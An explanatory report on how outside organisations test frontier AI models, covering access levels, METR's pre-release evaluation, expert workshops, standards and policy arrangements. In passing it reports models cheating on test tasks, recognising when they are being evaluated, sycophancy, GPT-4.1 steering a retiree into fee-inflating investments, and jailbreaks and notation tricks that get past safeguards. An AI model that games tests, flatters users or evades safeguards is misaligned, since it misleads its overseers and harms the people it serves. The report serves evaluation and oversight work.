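# Third-Party Evaluation of Frontier AI Models: Methods, Access, Standards and Open Questions

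## What third-party evaluation is and how a test is run

Third-party evaluation is the testing of AI models, and of the companies that develop them, by organisations the companies neither own nor run. It deals mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and with large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or acting against the wishes of the people operating it. The practice is recent. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), and the British government has run a testing institute since November 2023. Most testing before release still depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary pledge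 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Evaluators told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that the field had no common rules for dealings between them and the companies.

### The basic terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than one year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, qualifies, while GPT-4 has long since ceased to. The paper defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation operating it. Putting two hundred virology questions to a model and marking the answers is an evaluation. An audit is more demanding, because a qualified party must examine a company's records, systems and claims to check that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a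 standard. If a developer states that it monitors every internal use of its newest model, an auditor would want to see the logs and talk to the staff who read them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by isolating its internal use of the model more strictly, encrypting the saved copies and monitoring everything it did. Developers report such judgements in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025,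 OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and placed it below that level in AI self-improvement.

Evaluators who test a model before release work on a checkpoint, a version saved at a particular point in training. A checkpoint from three weeks before launch may differ from the version the public gets. The model runs in a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that let it, for example, run a program, read the error message and try again. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability, for example by rewriting an unclear prompt or letting the model work for longer. Without elicitation, a low score may reflect a weak attempt rather than the limit of the model's ability.

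The remaining terms concern access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers. Grey-box access opens some of the internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each word it wrote, which helps to tell a near miss from a hopeless guess, or might train the model further on data they choose. White-box access is full access. A researcher can observe and even alter the activations, the numbers passing through the network, while the model works on an answer.

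Researchers draw the boundaries between these access categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, as black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count access to helpful-only models, versions without trained refusals, as black-box, although ordinary customers cannot obtain them. A plain list of what the evaluator received is therefore more useful to a reader than the label alone.

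### What the tests measure

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it attempts a task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening software of companies selling synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a helpful-only version found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. The launch candidate, with its safeguards in place, refused the task outright, so either result alone would give a very misleading picture of the model.

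Safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities, therefore need separate tests. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested it with a mixture of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biological prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times through each of three staged scenarios, where it could let a man die, blackmail someone or leak documents. The model took the harmful action in none of the thirty runs. This is only partly reassuring, because zero in thirty is still compatible with a true rate of nearly one in ten if the runs are independent and alike. A model may also behave better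 when it recognises that a scenario is a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

Finally, some assessments evaluate the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined what AI agents might do inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models. What the agents might do depends on the model and just as much on the company's monitoring and rules, which no set of test questions will reveal.

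### A pre-release test, step by step

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a convenient example because METR published a dated log of it. METR wanted to judge whether the model or its likely successors over the next six months could largely automate AI research or survive on their own outside human control.

A test starts with a standard non-disclosure agreement. In the extracts that OpenAI has published from its agreements with outside testers, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself, and the tester must submit any publication for written approval. The evaluator must also be able to keep information secret. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal code names for unreleased models, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. Only the researchers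 on a given test may see the model's outputs. Telling an outsider that METR does *not* have access to a particular model counts as a slip, because it narrows down which models METR might have.

The evaluator next gets access to the model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a version with visible reasoning a day later. It also sent OpenAI a questionnaire about matters that outside testing could not settle, including whether training had suppressed any relevant abilities or pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and whether OpenAI knew of evidence against METR's results. OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November. METR published a summary of the answers, noting that it had not verified them and had assumed they were true. OpenAI had supplied another checkpoint on 7 November and declared it final on the 11th, but on the 12th it warned that a bug might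 have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR produced its main results after that warning and published on 19 November, so they took at most a week.

A week is enough only if the tasks already exist. METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, each with an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person. Most of the estimates came from contractors who had done the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute prepares even more fully. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, describes how staff write and review the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before they use the model. They call this preregistration. It saves time and makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Ideally, each task also corresponds to a step on a specific path to harm. If the concern is an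 inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them.

The AI Security Institute uses several kinds of test. Automated question sets are quick to run and cover a lot of ground. Agent tasks have the model use a computer, often to find a hidden "flag" in a target system, which makes success easy to check. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have, for example, a search engine. The institute arranged these tests in tiers to avoid spending weeks on every model. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A surprising result triggers another one to two weeks of manual work, and a serious one leads to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several more weeks. The institute called this an ideal end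 state and left open how often the automated tests miss something that the slower tests would have caught. Such misses matter a great deal because the slower tests are run only if the automated ones find something.

Elicitation can take up much of the testing time. The institute's methods include better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, breaking the safeguards and building software around the model (a harness). It keeps the tasks it practises on separate from those it scores, to avoid overstating the result. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried Codex, OpenAI's own harness, because a model might do best with its maker's tools, but the model did much worse with it.

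Scoring turns the attempts into a number. METR's headline figure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it METR fits a logistic curve, which has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h came to about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50. At 80% reliability the figure drops to half an hour. With Codex as the harness the 50% horizon was below an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks.

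Scoring also requires judgement. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, where the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of solving the task, and METR's staff confirmed 14. Marking those as failures cut the estimate by about an hour. The same decision had a much larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) estimated roughly 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 if it counts as success, and considered neither figure a robust measurement. When answers are in free text, evaluators commonly have another AI model mark them against an expert's rubric, after checking its marks against those of human experts.

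On 14 November METR sent a draft to OpenAI, whose communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides informally understood that the review was to check for confidential material. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information. SecureBio has a firmer rule for its own assessments. It says developers may identify confidential business information for redaction but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

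The developer may summarise the outside results in its system card, the evaluator may publish its own report, as METR did, and often both happen. SecureBio publishes separately so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Sometimes there is no finding to publish. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deceptive behaviour in models, received checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, includes the case in a list of testing times.

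### Who does the testing

The field is small. NPR quotes one estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and most of them specialise. Among the non-profits, METR focuses on what models can do autonomously over long tasks. Apollo Research (2026) focuses on loss of control, the danger that an AI system pursues its own aims and escapes correction. SecureBio has shifted from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it adds to anyone's ability to do harm, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Transluce builds tools for examining models' behaviour and internal workings. Among the commercial firms, Irregular tests offensive cyber skills, and Vals AI measures performance on professional work such as law and finance.

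Government bodies can draw on secret intelligence about real threats, which other evaluators lack. The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, as well as safeguards, autonomy and effects on society. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and focuses on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed.

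Academic and freelance researchers mostly test models that anyone can buy or download, so they don't need an invitation. Special


 evaluators can also work this way. METR's *Evaluation reports* include three on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, done without any company's involvement. Some individuals get earlier access. OpenAI has invited panels of scientists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice.

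### Why outsiders, and why it is hard for them

Developers test their own models at length, with better access than any outside evaluator. Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in this self-testing. A close-knit team overlooks what it does not expect, and the company deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell has an interest in selling it. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders have no launch date to meet, but they may not be able to replace the insiders. For example, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for harm. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and had outside assessors criticise the method.

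The most common complaint is a lack of time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. SecureBio agreed to five for GPT-6 Astra and got four, according to NPR. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues observe that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can seldom build new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators have little power to insist on more time, since the developer may withhold the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final checkpoint is too late for problems that start during development, as they did in the incidents of summer 2026. It calls for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work within the company.

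The science of evaluation is also immature. The AI Security Institute thought that, for this reason, an evaluation could not certify that a system is safe. Models' awareness of being evaluated has since made the problem worse. For example, METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was working on one of METR's tasks.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to organise the testing, and there are four main views. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wants developers to arrange outside assessments where they judge them useful, with the mix depending on the model and the risk. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Advocates of open research would rather protect large numbers of outside researchers from lawsuits and account bans, and give them an agreed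 way to report the flaws they find. Others argue that voluntary access will always be on the developer's terms, so the law should require tests and public authorities should license the evaluators.

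## What expert workshops have agreed on and left open

Since 2024, developers, evaluators, academics and officials have met several times to work out what outside testing needs. They have agreed fairly easily on how to run a test and write it up, but have made much less progress on who should get access to a model and on what terms.

### The October 2024 workshop

Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held an online workshop on 28 October 2024. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises its keynote and eleven talks. The speakers included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, an official of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and executives of HackerOne and Bugcrowd. These two companies run "bug bounty" schemes, in which firms reward outsiders for finding flaws in their software.

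Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said in her keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can bias the results. It also makes them less useful, because a test that a company designs for its own purposes is hard to compare with anyone else's and may reveal little about other settings. She called for legal protection for outside evaluators, a supply of trained people, and lawyers and auditors working alongside AI specialists.

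Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, began his career as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems. Penetration testers have established rules on whom to tell about a weakness and when. Carlini later worked on attacks that make a model reveal personal information from its training data or that steal parts of a commercial model, but he had no such rules for these. He wrote a paper and posted it online. A flaw in a model may affect every company that has built a product on it, and he did not know which of them to warn.

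Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, described three kinds of outside work there. OpenAI recruits experts to look for new risks and stress-test its systems, then turns their findings into new tests. It brings in specialists, such as the government AI institutes, to assess particular subjects. It also supports research on better evaluation methods, such as a collaboration with Stanford on a broad public set of tests. OpenAI helps arrange all three, so a researcher who tests a model uninvited doesn't clearly fit any of them. Ahmad also said that, with so many new evaluators, nobody had a clear way to tell which ones to trust and on which subjects.

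Deb Raji, a researcher at Berkeley and the Mozilla Foundation, spoke as an auditor and said that auditors had no protection against retaliation and few standards to follow, and that the companies they audited faced few consequences. She wanted audits to examine the whole setting in which people use a system as well as the model. She also thought that audits have limits and that governments should prohibit some uses of AI outright, because even a good audit doesn't solve the problem of a system that nobody should be using.

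### Whether AI flaws are like software bugs

The speakers disagreed about how closely flaws in AI systems resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, thought that people find both in very similar ways. Jonathan Spring of CISA wanted to handle AI vulnerabilities within the existing system for software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University, whose team coordinates responses to security flaws, insisted that AI is software. She estimated that ordinary secure development would have prevented about half the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems.

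Chowdhury thought AI was harder to deal with than software. AI systems are probabilistic, so the same prompt may produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a harmless one on the next. A researcher who finds a software bug can often point to the faulty code, and the vendor can replace it and check that the attack no longer works. With a model, it is often unclear what causes a harmful answer and therefore what would count as a fix. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, proposed a compromise: adapt the software industry's disclosure procedure to cover ethical and safety problems, and add a process for deciding disputed cases.

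McIlvenny's own estimate leaves the other half of the vulnerabilities unexplained, and she accepted that a weakness can lie in the model or anywhere in the software around it. Existing procedures should work well for a password left exposed in that software, but they are a poor fit for a model that gives women worse career advice than men.

The distinction also matters in law. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, explained on the legal panel that existing protections cover people who test software for security but do not clearly cover those who test a model for bias or toxic language. A lawyer defending a researcher will therefore need definitions, although McIlvenny had urged the participants to fix problems rather than argue about them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, defined AI security as protecting the system from the world and AI safety as protecting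 the world from the system.

Amit Elazari, who runs the policy firm OpenPolicy, thought that enthusiasm for red-teaming had outpaced protection for the people doing it. The panel said less about how often researchers actually come to harm. Geiger said that real examples of research abandoned for fear of the law would be very helpful in making the case, which suggests that campaigners had few.

### What became of the requests

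Many speakers agreed on the need for legal and technical protection for evaluators, more standardised and better coordinated procedures, and shared terminology. Evaluators have since gained some of this protection. In January 2026, HackerOne published a "safe harbour" that companies can adopt to promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI researchers (HackerOne, 2026). It is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

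The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes a similar promise for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Companies that sign it may not retaliate against independent evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The promise appears to cover only evaluators the company has admitted under its own criteria, which leaves out researchers with ordinary accounts. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for stronger terms in later versions. Both schemes depend on companies signing up, whereas Geiger wanted to change the law. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne has pressed the US Justice Department to explain how the department's policy on good-faith security research applies to AI.

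Carlini's problem now has a prototype solution. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they still differed widely: one form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three of the twelve systems allowed anonymous reports. The group, which includes Ghosh and McIlvenny, built a single form that accepts every kind of flaw and can address one report to many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that warning a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When the system launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

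There has been less progress on the requests for standard procedures and shared terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still finds little consensus on how to conduct an outside assessment, what it should cover, or how to disclose and act on the results.

### Whether governments should require access

Legal protection is of little use to evaluators who cannot access the model. On 27 November 2024, the Berlin think tank interface and the Oxford Martin School held a three-hour workshop on whether governments should require developers to grant access. Participants included policymakers, technical experts, and people from industry, civil society and research institutions. The organisers started from the view that nearly everyone favours outside scrutiny, but that access is mostly voluntary and this may not be enough.

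interface's *What Third-Party AI System Access Provisions, If Any, Should Be Mandated* (2024) lists the matters under discussion rather than any conclusions. One was practical: who should be eligible for access, and what equipment and security they would need. Another was how far a mandate should go. At the lower end, a law might require only a minimal test before release. A more ambitious one might give researchers access afterwards, with terms that depend on the study or the legal duty in question.

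The European code has since partly answered this question. Its signatories agree to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company need not do so for a model that is about as safe as one it has already shown to be safe. The code gives no figure for "an adequate number", so a company could reasonably claim to comply by giving access to very few evaluators.

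### What the government institutes agree on

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Until recently it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement.

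Most of the eight points of agreement concern good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and should set it up to measure either the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did, and include estimates of uncertainty. Other people should be able to repeat the work. A report should describe each test separately and give its main findings in language a non-specialist can follow. The members also agreed that tests should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one language may fail in another.

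NIST (2026), whose centre CAISI hosted the meeting, called these eight points a "preliminary consensus". They are useful, but few evaluators would have objected to any of them. None of them covers how much access an evaluator should have, who should pay for the evaluation, or what a developer must do with a bad result.

The members left five questions open:

- whether every test needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm
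- what to test first when money, people and time are short
- how much to publish when the details might help someone misuse a model
- how flexible a standard template for reports should be
- how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model

By the network's next technical meeting, in Seoul in July 2026, three members had published answers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use AI through applications, so evaluators should test applications as well as models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, favours openness, with exceptions for material such as data on biological weapons or methods of breaking safeguards. The French institute recommends asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with quick tests. UK AISI's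 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports all three answers, each of which is one institute's view. The network's first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers automated tests but leaves out agents, safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave.

### How much access is enough

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, addressed the question of access, which the network had not. Its taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and discussed the results at a meeting on 12 May 2026. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* doesn't give the year of that meeting, but it must have followed the 2025 workshops, because participants discussed a table of risks that the taskforce had drawn up in them.

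The May meeting was about what counts as "sufficient and appropriate access". Participants thought that black-box access had once been enough but no longer was, because models have become more capable and evaluation awareness can distort results. To get more representative results, evaluators may need the model's unedited reasoning and some view of its internal workings. Deeper access also increases how much a thief could steal or a careless evaluator could leak.

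The taskforce's table sets types of access against types of security risk and rates most combinations low, medium or high. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) conclude that letting evaluators alter a model's internals carries the most risk, because an intruder could change how the model behaves. Querying the model is among the least risky types of access, although even this can help someone copy its abilities. The ratings rest on expert judgement and the evidence then available, and Hurel and colleagues want to check them against real evaluations.

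They recommended that the field first adopt common names for the different levels of access, and did not try to define sufficient access. The participants in May likewise wanted a shared framework before any final model of regulation. This order is sensible, but it means that an evaluator negotiating with a developer today has no agreed minimum to cite.

Google, itself a developer, sponsored this study of the dangers of giving outsiders access to frontier models. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists Google and Google DeepMind staff among the members, alongside people from METR, Irregular and other evaluators. Hurel and colleagues nevertheless criticise developers for restricting access so tightly that evaluators cannot work properly.

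### What the meetings had in common, and who was missing

Access, shared terms and protection come up at nearly all these meetings, but participants differ on what needs protecting. Speakers at the October 2024 meeting wanted to protect researchers from companies. The RUSI taskforce mainly wanted to protect companies' models from theft and leaks, though it also proposed legal cover for good-faith research.

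The time evaluators get for testing has received less attention than their complaints would suggest. It doesn't appear in Stanford HAI's account of the October workshop, and the government network treats it as one of several scarce resources. Hurel and colleagues propose automatically expiring passwords and time limits on red-teaming, which make theft harder but can also cut a test short.

Some subjects became prominent only later. AI agents received little attention in October 2024, but by July 2026 the network had chosen them as the focus of its next guidance. In June 2026 regulators took up Ahmad's question about which evaluators to trust, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications. The risks from AI that developers use inside their own companies became prominent through METR's work with four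 developers in early 2026 rather than through these meetings.

Who took part helps to explain the differences. Nobody from METR, Apollo Research or a government AI institute spoke in October 2024, and the discussion was mostly about products already on sale. The RUSI taskforce included several organisations that test models before release, but it set aside open-weight models and testing by regulators. Neither China nor India belongs to the government network, although its members planned to meet at India's AI summit in 2026. RUSI's participants called for more involvement from outside the West. A closed workshop on safety testing in Singapore in December 2024 was a partial exception. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, held it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation for just over 20 people from more than six countries.

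Four disputes remain that discussion is unlikely to settle without evidence. The RUSI participants believed that deeper access would produce better evaluations, but that leaves open what evaluators inside a company find that they would have missed from outside, and whether those findings justify the security risk. The network's members agreed that results should hold outside the test, but did not establish how far today's tests meet that standard, especially when a model detects that it is being tested. Chowdhury's objection to companies grading themselves also applies in part to outsiders who depend on those companies for access or money. Raji's complaint that audited companies face few consequences raises the question of whether developers change anything when an outsider finds a problem.

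## The case for testing arranged by the developers

Evaluators usually get to test a model before release because its developer invited them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, explains the reasoning for this arrangement in a report on how its member companies use outside assessors. The Forum thinks a developer's own staff should carry out the main risk assessment because they know the system best. Developers should bring in outsiders when they add something, such as a second check, a different method or knowledge the company lacks. In the Forum's view, outside assessment complements the company's own safety work but cannot replace it.

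The Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and it stresses that the field has no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities. If so, there is reason to think a fixed legal duty would come too early, since lawmakers would have to prescribe tests on which experts have not agreed. The Forum itself doesn't argue against legal duties, and its report leaves out regulatory compliance.

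### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests and the conclusions it draws from them. If a company reports that its model tested just below the threshold for autonomous AI research, an assessor can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring. According to the Forum, reruns often reveal errors in how the company ran the test, or scores that change with small differences in wording. The assessor can also review the method without running anything, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or only skill at puzzles. Finally, the assessor can check the whole argument from test results to release decision for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But a review of the test design alone will not find a bug in the code, and the company's documents describe the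 safeguards as designed, which may not be how they work under attack.

For robustness, the assessor applies independent methods to the same question, because a conclusion is more credible if several groups reach it in different ways. The Forum's examples are METR's tasks for autonomous research and Apollo Research's tests for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims. This function also covers attacks on the safeguards. For example, a chemist might get past a filter by writing the name of a compound in an unusual notation, which a general tester would be unlikely to try.

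Supplementation adds skills or staff to the developer's own assessment. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help design a test of whether a model gives dangerous laboratory advice. This can greatly improve the test, but the specialist is helping to produce the developer's evidence rather than checking it. A reader who sees "external experts" in a system card should therefore find out which of the three jobs they did.

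### When a third party is worth using

The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is approaching or has passed a dangerous-capability threshold, when the developer is trying a new kind of safeguard, and when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far below the thresholds, confirming a few selected results may be enough. For one near or above them, the Forum suggests adding tests that use independent methods. The choice also depends on how the company will release the model and what expertise it has in-house. Assessors should show that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and should receive only what they need.

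The weakness of this rule is that the developer's own tests determine how close a model seems to be to a threshold. If those tests understate what the model can do, it will look safe and receive the least outside scrutiny, even though an outsider would be most useful in that case. Spot checks on models that seem harmless would reduce the problem, but the Forum leaves the decision to the developer.

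### How OpenAI arranges its outside tests

OpenAI's November 2025 account of its practice matches the Forum's three functions fairly closely. The company says it commissions independent evaluations, asks outsiders to review its methods, and has specialists try the model on problems from their own fields.

Outside groups tested GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and for scheming and deception. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints and some of its own results. Testers in biology and cybersecurity received versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, which can reveal deliberate underperformance. By default, however, OpenAI offers only models it intends to release. It provides deeper access when it considers this necessary for a critical safety question.

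The clearest success in the account is the outside review of OpenAI's retraining experiment with gpt-oss. Over several weeks, the reviewers examined transcripts and details of the training, then recommended changes. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the others, so anyone can see what effect the advice had.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, and says that this compensation never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the compensation.

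### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A developer can also ask a rival to test its models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the ordinary API, with some external safety filters relaxed so that they would not block the tests.

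Anthropic concentrated on how models behave in difficult, simulated situations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes an automated auditor, a version of Claude, that held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored them, in nearly all cases without being told which model was being tested. Bowman and colleagues found no model severely misaligned, and o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with harmful requests. In one conversation, a simulated financial adviser asked GPT-4.1 to invest the savings of a retired widow who was worried about volatility. GPT-4.1 proposed a portfolio that included cryptocurrency and funds that magnify gains and losses, and that would have roughly tripled the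 adviser's fees. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals, although in one scenario the gap with o3 closed after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more things up. In the tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall, and Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off.

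Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's flagship o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work well with that model. OpenAI's testers found some of their attacks by probing OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude, which may have made Claude look stronger than it was.

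The exercise shows that a developer will publish unflattering findings about its own models if it has agreed to do so in advance. It is weaker evidence that such tests catch what the developer has missed, because OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched research priorities OpenAI already had. All the models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect the decision to release them.

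### Why a fixed duty might come too early

The exercise supports the argument that developers know their systems best. If Anthropic, with its money and staff, could not adapt its tools to a rival's flagship model within a few weeks, a small non-profit will often do worse. But outsiders lack this knowledge partly because developers don't share it. Better documentation and more time would help, whether or not a law required the test.

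Security is a more serious concern. Useful tests may require a model without its safeguards or details of how those safeguards work, and either would be valuable to a thief. According to the Forum, few organisations can assess models both rigorously and securely. If developers had to admit outsiders, they could therefore end up using evaluators who cannot keep secrets. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring evaluators to have good security before they get access, but this would leave fewer evaluators to choose from.

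The best argument for waiting is the state of the science. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR it is very hard to ensure test results are informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex. For example, METR's time horizon measure seemed to work in November 2025, and a law passed then might well have required it. By June 2026, METR itself did not trust the figures it got for GPT-5.6 Sol, but such a law would still have required developers to pay for the measurement.

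A bad compulsory test could also falsely reassure people. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks and do more to protect AI companies than people. But this is a campaign group's policy advice, and voluntary tests carry the same danger, because a company can commission a narrow test and mislead its customers by advertising the favourable result.

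### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pledge to work with outside evaluators. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. The companies agree to four "layers of controls and audits":

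- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agree to meet to establish standards, and they accept that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. The developers' case is roughly that practice should come before rules.

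Under the commitment, the external evaluator assesses only whether the company's controls and monitoring work as intended. An auditor might do this largely by inspecting logs and procedures, without independently measuring how much the model could help someone make a weapon. The reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the four clauses contain no promise to publish them.

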